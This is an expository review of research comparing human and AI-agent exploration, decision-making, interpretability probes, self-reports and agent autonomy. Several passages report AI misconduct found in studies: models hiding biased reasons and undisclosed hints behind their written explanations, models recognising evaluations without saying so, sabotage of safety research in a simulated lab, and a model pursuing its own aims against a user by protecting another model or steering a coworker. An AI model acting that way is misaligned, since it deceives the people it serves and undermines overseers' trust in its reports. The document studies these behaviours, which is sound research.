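| Plays with a rough description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |

People and agents both drew on games they already knew. One participant thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. An agent compared another game to peg solitaire. Such analogies help only if the player gives up the bad ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 plays by two earlier 2026 models, found that the models often based a whole theory of a game on a visual resemblance. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, a game about matching a key to a goal, as a version of Breakout and scored zero.

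Both groups also recovered from most of their errors, but this is partly a result of how the researchers chose the plays, since someone who finishes a game has overcome most of the mistakes that stood in the way. The error counts are also unreliable for comparing the groups. Agents recorded about five wrong conclusions per play and people about one in every ten plays, but agents wrote their beliefs down in notes and code, where false statements are easy to find. People said more often than agents that they didn't understand a rule (79 times versus 29).

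A rough description leaves out some of a rule's conditions, timing or distances. One participant in the maze game said that an enemy was following the player's path. The participant planned to lead it on a detour but didn't work out how many moves behind it was. An agent playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five coordinates and noted that a round trip took eight moves.

The harnesses account for some of this precision. A rule written as a program has to contain definite numbers, and VISTA lets a model read the exact colour value of any pixel, which people can't do by eye. The measure counts any play with at least one rough description, so players who talk for longer have more chances to give one. The human plays averaged about 950 actions, compared with about 290 for VISTA with Claude Opus 5. The figures of 50% and 14.3% show that these agents left a more exact record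 than people did, but the underlying models may still be able to work with a rough idea.

Exploration without a hypothesis means trying something to see what happens. One participant, for example, said they did not know what some purple objects were, clicked them, and then tried jumping another piece over them. This kind of exploration made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7% of agents'. The size of that gap is uncertain because another 35.5% of the agents' actions fell into a mixed category, compared with 0.1% of people's. If all of those mixed actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, the agents' total would be about 46%, slightly above the human one. The records may also differ because an agent usually writes a reason before each move, and writing a reason tends to produce a hypothesis.

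In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025 explore 43 small grid worlds with no goal, then tested what they had learned. Players could reset a world to its starting state at any time. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of the sequence they had just tried. Repeating a sequence with one step changed is a simple controlled experiment. The overlap between the actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the worlds.

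People also scored higher in that study, although the human score was the 80th percentile on each problem, not the average. The models are more than a year old, and the 2026 agents may explore differently. Still, the result suggests that people and at least some models experiment differently, and it doesn't rely on what either said.

### What successful plays leave out

Liu and colleagues' percentages for human players cover only those who finished. In ARC Prize's own recordings of the same games, most attempts were incomplete. People who gave up might have explored less, or explored a great deal without forming a usable idea, so the contrast with agents might be larger or smaller for them. In the online study, giving up on one game also ended the session, so the most persistent players could contribute the most plays.

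The people's speech and the agents' written reasoning are different kinds of evidence. The people spoke while they acted, had been told not to hurry, and had no notes to consult. The agents wrote before they acted, often in a format their harness prescribed, and what they wrote may not reflect the real cause of a move. The agents' developers were also aiming for a high score on a benchmark that penalises extra moves.

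How a game is presented also affects how well a player does. Han and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 47% just by replacing grids of numbers with pictures. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rebuilt the logic of five of the games, as closely as they could, in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the original benchmark, cleared every level of these versions, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Some of the apparent difference in how people and agents explore may therefore come from how easily each can see the board.

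GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also produced some of the plays, assigned most of the labels. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 97 of 100 recognition dates and all 30 labels for the purpose of an action, though agreement on all 30 is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Accepting a plausible label is also easier than arriving at the same one independently, and the November study shows how much that can matter.

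### LS20, move by move

In LS20, the player walks to a goal that opens only when a "key", a small figure in the corner of the screen, matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles change the key. On level 1, the player has to step once on a white plus, which rotates the key, and then walk to the goal.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared 18 completed human plays, recorded at university workshops, with plays by the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to SemiAnalysis, Alibaba released the model in August 2026, and its main network has 125 billion parameters, with 6 billion active at a time. The researchers ran a compressed version on a single graphics card.

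In the human play described in detail, the person stepped on the plus at move 24. The key turned to match the goal, and the person paused for 3.6 seconds. The way to the goal was open, but the person stepped off the plus and, at move 26, back onto it, which turned the key again and undid the match. The person paused again, for 4.5 seconds. By then the person had seen the plus work twice and knew that it could undo the match as well as make it.

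The model stepped on the plus at move 17. In its written reasoning, it mentioned the flash that signals a match but said that it had collected the plus. It then began a seven-move route to the goal. At this point, either picking up the plus or turning the key could have unlocked the goal. The goal would open under either explanation, so reaching it could not show which was right. The model corrected itself nine replies later, when it wrote that "the plus was NEVER collected".

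In nine of the 18 human plays, the player turned the key a second time before entering the goal, and in eight of those nine the player stepped off the plus and straight back onto it. The model turned the key a second time in one of its four comparable plays. Aioanei and colleagues call the human pattern "momentum", meaning that a player keeps investigating an unanswered question even when the goal is within reach. They suggest that a drive to understand may explain it, but say that their evidence does not establish a motive.

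The numbers are too small to show that people do this more often than the model. In four plays by the same model with an earlier harness, it stepped on the plus once, five times, five times and nine times. In at least two of the three plays with repeats, it stepped on the plus again because it had mistaken the match for the end of the level. A second turn can therefore come from confusion as well as curiosity, and the same is true of people. Also, the model went straight to its goal partly because its instructions told it to look for "the shortest reliable sequence" towards it, while the people had no instructions about how to play.

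Later levels provide firmer evidence that the model's understanding was incomplete. Level 3 adds a tile that changes the key's colour. In all four of its earlier plays, the model correctly identified the tile as soon as the level began, and in one it called the tile a "color wheel". In three of those plays, it then walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In the seven human recordings that the researchers could replay on the current version of the game, every player stepped on the colour tile before the turning tile. Six of the seven finished the game, while the model's plays ended on levels 4, 5, 5 and 6.

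One of the model's failures on level 3 came from a rule it had not checked properly. A bar on the screen shows how many moves remain. The model printed 17 measurements of the bar. Eight suggested that each move used up four cells, and three contradicted this. The model still used the four-cell rule to plan a 45-move route and predicted that eight cells would be left at the end, but the game stopped at move 22.

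To find out how common this was, the researchers had other AI models read 50 plays in which the Qwen model had got stuck on a level. Every play contained a stated rule. The readers judged that the model had properly tested its rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and not tested it in 14. The researchers then had 32 of the plays read again without the earlier labels. This second reading found a proper test in 21 of those plays, compared with 8 in the first reading. The written criteria were the same both times but were applied with different strictness. Liu and colleagues report no blind second reading, so their figures on hypothesis testing could be just as sensitive to who does the labelling.

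### Replays from a fixed point, with and without help

Aioanei and colleagues tested several explanations for why a model failed at a game, such as that it overlooked a clue. They restored the board and the model's conversation to a moment before the failure, then let the model continue ten times with a hint and ten times without one, with the same limit each time on how much it could write.

The clearest case was VC33, a game that players control by clicking. The model had made seven clicks in one go. The fourth turned a bar orange and the fifth turned it grey again, but the harness showed the model only the boards before and after all seven. The hint stated that orange had appeared after the fourth click and gave the location of that board in the model's records. Another kind of hint described an animation the model had seen earlier, such as being thrown across the board in LS20.

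| Restored moment | Completed without a hint | Completed with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| VC33, first play | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| VC33, another play | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Three other games, colour hint | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| LS20 level 3, animation hint | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| LF52 level 2, animation hint | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The colour hint helped in the game the researchers designed it for and made no detectable difference in the other three. In LS20, chance could explain the improvement, and the hint did not change the behaviour that had made the model lose a life. The model visited the colour tile before trying the goal in 8 of 20 continuations with the hint and 8 of 20 without it.

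The results without hints matter more for comparisons with people. At four of these moments, all from plays that had failed, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts without hints. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do. The play in which the model walked straight to the goal is weak evidence too, since the model might have gone back to the plus on another attempt.

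Specific facts helped the model more than general advice. In one game, its next step matched that of a successful play in 15 of 32 replies without help, in 3 of 16 after five sentences of advice on checking its work, and in 15 of 16 when a note stated the fact it had missed. However, better next steps did not lead to better games. Over hundreds of full plays, the average score was 18.84 without a package of such notes and other aids and 19.19 with it, a difference well within the range of chance.

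### Training the model to check more

If the model fails because it doesn't test its rules, training it to test them should help. The researchers had the model rewrite 832 of its replies to include checks, kept the 736 that passed a filter, and fine-tuned the model on them. Then they ran the original and trained models once on each of 30 games not in the training data.

| Measure | Original | Trained |
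|---|---|---|
| Replies defining a rule that also checked it against past moves | 12 of 68 (18%) | 559 of 678 (82%) |
| Replies to a surprise that compared and tested expectations | 4 of 75 (5%) | 42 of 597 (7%) |
| Typical length of a reply, in tokens | 378 | 1,370 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

The fine-tuned model checked its rules far more often and played much worse. Both had 48 minutes per game, and the fine-tuned model spent more of that time writing. Fine-tuning may also have damaged other abilities, so the experiment does not prove that the checking caused the decline.

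The type of checking may matter as well. The model learned to compare a rule with moves it had already made, but it hardly improved at responding to surprises, which call for a new experiment. If two explanations both fit the past moves, rereading those moves can't show which is right. In LS20, the record up to the first turn couldn't show whether the plus was a coin or a switch, but one more step onto it would have. Every training example also contained a check, so the model had no examples of when to skip one. On the resource-rational view, it should skip any check that isn't worth the effort. People who turned the key again used a few extra moves to learn more, but nobody has yet tested whether those moves helped them on later levels.

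The study covers one compressed model of modest size. Aioanei and colleagues scored at best 34.38% with it in competition, far below the strongest 2026 agents, so we can't infer from its behavior how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 explores.

### What equal scores can conceal

Two players can finish a level in the same number of moves with different ideas of what they did. In one play from ARC Prize's review of earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game in 37 actions. Its written explanation, that clicking teleported its character, was wrong, but the level was easy enough that this didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered.

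Players can also reach perfect or near-perfect scores in different ways. With Claude Opus 5, VISTA scored 100% on the public games by looking back at stored images and keeping notes in ordinary language. Schema scored about 99% with other Claude models, which turned each game into a program. ARC Prize reports that Astra, in the standard harness, invented a shorthand in which an entry such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded where the player was and what it was carrying. A person who thinks "that thing follows me" can finish the same kind of game. These players might do equally well until something in the game changes. Liu and colleagues propose games too complex to model pixel by pixel, where a rough account might be an advantage.

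Evaluators can expose such differences if, after a success, they present a situation where the rival explanations lead to different actions. LS20 does this on its second level, where the player must turn the key three times. A player who still believes collecting the plus once is enough will walk to the goal and find it closed.

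## What happens inside the network when an agent chooses

In the game studies, researchers had to infer from a player's moves and words how it reached a decision. With an open model, they can also record the network's activity while it chooses, then alter that activity and see whether the choice changes. When an agent chooses badly, this helps them tell whether it lacked the information it needed or had it and failed to use it, which behaviour alone leaves open.

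### How a probe reads a network

A network processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. In gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, each list has 2,880 numbers. Researchers use a probe to try to read one fact from such a list.

To test whether an agent's internal activity contains information about whether a door in a game is open, researchers could put the agent in many positions, record the list of numbers h at one layer just before it acts, and label each recording "open" or "closed". They would then look for weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b that make the score w·h + b positive when the door is open and negative when it is closed. They would test the formula on new positions, because with 2,880 weights it can memorise a small set of examples. They would also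 compare it with a simple rule that needs no access to the network.

Even if a probe passes these tests, the network may not use the information it detects. A network that reads a product page will probably encode the brand name in its activity even if its choice depends only on the price. Researchers also train probes on the correct answers, so a complex probe might learn to work out an answer that the network never computes. They often prefer linear probes for this reason, because these can only weight numbers and add them up.

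### Better actions that the agents did not take

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read the value of each action, meaning how well things will probably turn out if the agent takes it. They tested gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The first task was to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid within 24 steps. The agent could see only the four neighbouring cells, but the harness kept a map of everything the agent had seen and included it in each prompt. The researchers based the value of a move on how many steps would then remain on the shortest route to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. They trained the probe on 1,200 maps and used 200 others to choose its settings and test it.

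The second task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that matches an instruction and earns a reward between 0 and 1. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the same agent continue from that click 40 times and averaged the rewards. They then used the probe to predict which of two products had the higher average.

| Task and model | Agent chose the better action | Probe identified it | Probe right, agent wrong |
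|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, gpt-oss-20b | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% |

On the grid, the probe was almost always right, even when a wall forced a detour and a rule based on distance alone would fail. Another probe recovered all 25 cells of the agent's map 72% to 80% of the time. The agents' mistakes therefore did not come from a general failure to encode the map. Yet Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 13% of maps, and in 81% of its runs it went back and forth between the same actions.

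The shopping results are harder to interpret. The agents picked the better of two products about half the time, but the test covered only close decisions, where an agent sometimes picked a different product when the researchers repeated the choice. Counting the words a product shared with the instruction also predicted the better product well, so the probe may partly have been measuring how closely the text matched.

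The probes read the networks before the agents had written any reasoning. The Qwen models had no reasoning mode, and gpt-oss-20b ran at low effort. The gap between what a network represents and what the agent does could therefore be smaller in an agent that reasons at length.

### Changing the activity to see what it does

A causal intervention changes a network's activity while keeping the prompt the same, so if the choice changes, it must depend on something in the altered activity. But changing only what a probe reads may not change the choice. Suppose a network represents a product's value in two numbers that always rise and fall together. A probe learns to read the first number, but the network's choice depends on the second. Raising only the first number changes the probe's estimate but not the choice, while raising both changes the choice too.

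Luo and colleagues tried both kinds of edit. One pushed the activity in the direction that the probe reads. For the other, which they call Natural Value Transport, they measured how the activity normally changes when values change. On the grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one cell was either blocked or free. In the shop, they compared products with different estimated values. From these pairs, they fitted a matrix B that converts a difference in value, Δv, into a difference in activity, Δh:

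Δh ≈ BΔv

To make an agent favour an action, the researchers added αBδv to the network's activity, where δv is the desired change in value and α is the strength of the edit. As controls, they made edits of the same size, some derived from shuffled data and others in random directions.

Edits in the probe's direction had small or inconsistent effects. Natural Value Transport shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, especially in later layers. The shuffled and random edits did not reproduce this pattern, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

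The researchers then used the method while the agents worked. The probe picked the action that looked best, and the edit pushed the agent towards it. The success rate on 100 new maps rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Average rewards in the shop rose by between 0.03 and 0.09.

The smaller gains on the grid could be due to chance. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best valid move, which may explain part of the improvement there. Marking a cell as blocked changes the network's representation of the map as well as the values of the moves, so the edit may have worked by making the agent act as if a wall had moved. The experiment shows that activity associated with value can influence a choice, but not that an agent without such edits chooses by computing a value for each action and comparing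 those values.

### What an agent represents, reports and does

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that wrote out its reasoning before each move. The agent, built on gpt-oss-20b, could see an entire nine-by-nine grid and had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

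Before the agent reasoned, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they placed it within one cell of its true location 95.5% of the time. After it reasoned, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key, 88.6% for the door and 60.8% for location within one cell. The agent may still have kept track of where it was, because the grid was still in the text it could read. The probes examined only the last three tokens of its reasoning, which may have had more to do with its next move.

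The researchers also asked the model about the same positions in separate runs. In 33 positions linked to failures, it answered 94% of questions about neighbouring walls correctly. For three decisions where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked. The questions may have prompted it to check, so these answers show what the model could work out, not necessarily what it used when it moved.

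To compare the agent's information with its actions, Okcu and colleagues estimated how much the agent valued each position from the moves it made. They then divided the loss from a poor move into two parts. In their worked example, an agent is unsure where it is. Given its uncertainty, moving right is worth 2.47 on average and moving up is worth 3.95. If it could learn its position before choosing, it could expect 5.34. An agent that moves right loses:

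- 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48 by not taking the best action given what it knows, which the researchers call the belief–action gap
- 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39 because it does not know its position

Across all decisions, reasoning reduced the average belief–action gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so better knowledge of the position does not explain the improvement. These figures are rough because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated the values separately before and after reasoning, which makes the two gaps harder to compare.

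In a more direct test, researchers tracked 1,276 decisions as they formed by cutting off the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and making it choose immediately. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In a typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the text contained a clear conclusion, the preference had nearly always settled before that conclusion appeared, typically 523 tokens earlier.

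When the preferred move changed, the accuracy of the reported facts about the position rarely changed with it. The researchers checked six reported facts, such as whether there was a wall to the left, at 682 points where the preferred move changed. One or more of the reports went from right to wrong or from wrong to right at only 14 of those points.

### Editing the reasoning and editing the network

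The text still strongly influenced the move. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally made from the prompt.

The researchers could change the model's decision by adding one sentence in which it appeared to double-check the grid and decide that its second choice was correct. When the model had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. When that probability was 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases.

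Edits to the internal activity did much less. A probe could predict how settled the decision was from the network's activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. Pushing this activity towards a chosen move worked 3.6% of the time, as often as a random push. Replacing the activity at all 12 tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

The probe and the edits gave different results partly because the probe measured how settled the decision was, while the edits tried to change which move the agent made. The network could also still use the rest of its reasoning. But the results show that a successful probe can be a poor guide to where an intervention will work, and that this agent's written reasoning helped determine its actions.

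### What written reasons leave out

An agent's reasoning can cause its choice and still omit what shaped the reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, rejected one and approved the other. In the rejection, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as too great a problem; in the approval, it said other strengths outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

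The researchers tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. Another language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. A factor counted as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30% of changed decisions. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 points and usually didn't give gender as a reason. In lending, both Gemma 3 models approved applications more often when they suggested good English.

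Some of the changed decisions would have changed anyway, because small differences in wording can change the outcome of a close case. In those cases the applicant's background wasn't the reason, so the low rate at which explanations mentioned it doesn't measure how often a model left out its real reason. But the overall shifts towards one group are real effects, and a person reading the explanations would usually have missed them. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models, although sometimes only to call them irrelevant.

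The cause of a model's answer is easier to identify when researchers insert a hint suggesting an answer and see whether the model adopts it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined which written steps affected the final answer in 100 examples. Adding a hint made the model switch to the suggested answer in 58 of them, and in another 37 the model already gave that answer without the hint. In both groups, far fewer of the steps affected the answer once the hint was added, even though the reasoning could still look like an argument for that answer.

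Training may help models disclose what influenced their answers. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which hints led models to switch from correct answers to wrong ones. One hint was a block of metadata that presented the wrong answer as peer-reviewed. A model trained with an existing method adopted that answer without mentioning the metadata, while a model trained with a new method mentioned it. The second model still followed the hint, so its explanation was more honest but its decision was no better.

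### Asking a model for its decision weights

The hint experiments test whether a model volunteers a reason, but researchers can also ask it directly how much each factor mattered. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. They trained the models on choices by 100 fictional decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each had random weights for five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

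The researchers estimated the weights behind the models' new choices, then asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations. The correlation between estimated and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. It was close to zero for the original models, which had not learned these preferences, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports about half of the decision-makers, and the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Reports also became more accurate for preferences that had not been trained into the models.

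A model could report its choices accurately without looking inward. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to make the choices might separately have taught the models to describe them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence that choosing and reporting rely on the same computations.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on similar choices. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). After three times as much training, the first correlation rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report anything. The researchers then made 32 pairs of models by adding small sets of trainable parameters to the early and late versions and teaching each pair a new character's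 preferences. The two models in each pair chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices.

For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but those to choosing peaked at layer 49.

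As a causal check, Atkinson and colleagues kept only the parts of the network that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that, in these models, accurate reports draw on some of what drives the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't reliably identify an individual model that reports inaccurately. The preferences were also simple weighted sums, which may not be true of choices in real tasks.

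### How well people explain their own choices

People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts their best-known example, in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position. Instead, they cited differences in quality that did not exist.

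In choice-blindness experiments, people explain a choice they did not make. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly swapped the faces. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Wu ran a similar experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of answers written by AI and noticed 9% of 200 swaps. One participant rejected an answer about the name "morning star", then praised that same answer as specific and accurate.

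Wu also told 15 language models that they had chosen the option they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. However, the models could reread their earlier answers, while the people had to rely on memory. When the earlier answer contained a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, accepted the claim 51.7% of the time instead of 1.5%. Six models still rejected it almost every time. The models' results therefore depend heavily on what the harness keeps in the conversation, so they are a poor match for human memory.

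People's introspection looks more accurate in more recent research than it did in Nisbett and Wilson's. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then report how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

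To test whether people were inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed those choices to observers and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The researchers take this as evidence that people have some knowledge of their own weights that observers can't get from the choices. The people who had made the choices were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their whole method, including whether they had used only the best attribute, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

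The two sets of human findings are compatible because the studies asked participants for different things. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes and asked about each one, while Nisbett and Wilson's participants would have had to think of position themselves. Similarly, models can give fairly accurate weights for listed attributes but often fail to mention a hint or an applicant's religion. This similarity is in what people and models report, and it could have different causes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reached correlations of about 0.75 only after training on correct reports, and the people had no such training.

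### When a model suspects a test

An experiment can also mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. This finding does not show how often models suspect that an online shop is fake, and a model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion.

Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity as well as its text to look for unstated awareness of being tested, and this method has the same limits as any other probe. They can also compare tests with real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. It separately studied whether the models could tell evaluations from deployment.

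People who know someone is watching may behave differently too. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers drew this comparison when they decided that Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour under testing was not malicious. The participants in most human baselines also know they are in a study. If both the people and the agent know they are being tested, the comparison can still be fair, but the results may not carry over to ordinary life. The practical risk is that an agent behaves well in the test but differently in actual use.

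### What would count as the same mechanism

Da Pelo and colleagues require anyone who claims that a person and a network share a mechanism to say at what level they match. Suppose the claim is that both assign a value to each pair of headphones and buy the pair with the higher value. Researchers would need to find activity in the network that tracks each product's value, including for products and prices the network has not encountered before. Raising that activity for one pair should make the agent more likely to buy it, without changing what the network represents about its price or rating. Blocking the activity should disrupt the agent's choices between products but not its ability to read the page.

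Luo and colleagues provide partial evidence, having found activity that tracks value and edits that shift choices. But their most effective edits may also have changed information other than value. No one has yet run the full set of tests on a commercial shopping agent, and outside researchers would need access to its network to do so.

Human choice is harder to study from the inside. Brain scanners measure changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons by seconds and combine the signals of many thousands of them. Like training a probe on a network, finding a value signal in a scan doesn't show whether the brain uses that signal. For the same reason, Centaur's ability to predict brain activity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers can disturb a region with magnetic pulses or study people with brain injuries, but both the pulses and the injuries affect large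 areas, so researchers can't raise the value of one pair of headphones in someone's brain without changing other things too.

Atkinson and colleagues could compare choosing and reporting because both tasks used the same parts of one network. A brain and a language model have no parts in common, so researchers would have to match them by function, for example by showing that disrupting the value signal causes the same pattern of mistakes in both. Showing that two mechanisms differ is much easier. Centaur could recall 64 items perfectly, which was enough to rule out a human-like memory limit without a brain scan or a probe.

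## How much autonomy agents have and how it is limited

Nobody has shown that agents and people choose by the same mechanism, so a user can't assume that an agent will stop where a careful human assistant would. Somebody has to decide how much autonomy the agent gets, meaning how far it may act without a person choosing or approving each step. "Autonomy" can also mean an agent's ability to work unaided or its freedom to set its own goals, and limiting one of these three may not limit the others.

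### Ability, permission and goals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, concludes that users give the models less freedom than the models could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In the study, only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long a person would need, and agents often work faster.

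The user and the harness determine how much permission an agent has. The same model has very little permission in a harness that requires approval for every command, and a great deal in one that holds the user's card details and never requires approval. Even a weak model can have a lot of permission.

All agents choose intermediate goals, such as comparing ratings before buying headphones. An agent that sets its own goals also chooses what to work towards, which may be something nobody asked for. Researchers at Anthropic used simulated deployments to study cases in which a model "pursues its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker.

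An agent needs no such motivation to cause trouble. It can break rules in pursuit of exactly the goal its user gave it.

### A scale based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies these levels to a headphone purchase.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Buying headphones |
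|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | The user asks for a comparison of two pages |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and either can take over | The user and the agent edit a shortlist together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences or expertise | The agent asks whether price or sound matters more |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or the step is risky | The user confirms the payment |
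| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or switch it off | The user sees the receipt |

The scale measures how much autonomy an agent is permitted. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the model's ability, so a developer can run a very capable model at level 1. They also propose certificates that would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate.

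The levels don't account for what is at stake. A level 5 agent that sorts holiday photos is less worrying than a level 3 agent that handles medical records. The levels also describe what a user is supposed to do, so someone who approves requests without reading them is still classed as an approver, though in practice they are an observer.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

Anthropic's study covers late 2025 and early 2026, and its most detailed figures come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval, watch the agent work, and interrupt it if they don't like what it is doing.

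Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

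| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two rising rates as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step before the agent takes it and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

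The figures show that experienced users still pay some attention, but not that they catch important mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder. Without a count of the errors users missed, the study can't show that watching works as well as approving. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because a user can run the code and see whether it works. Checking a legal or medical answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

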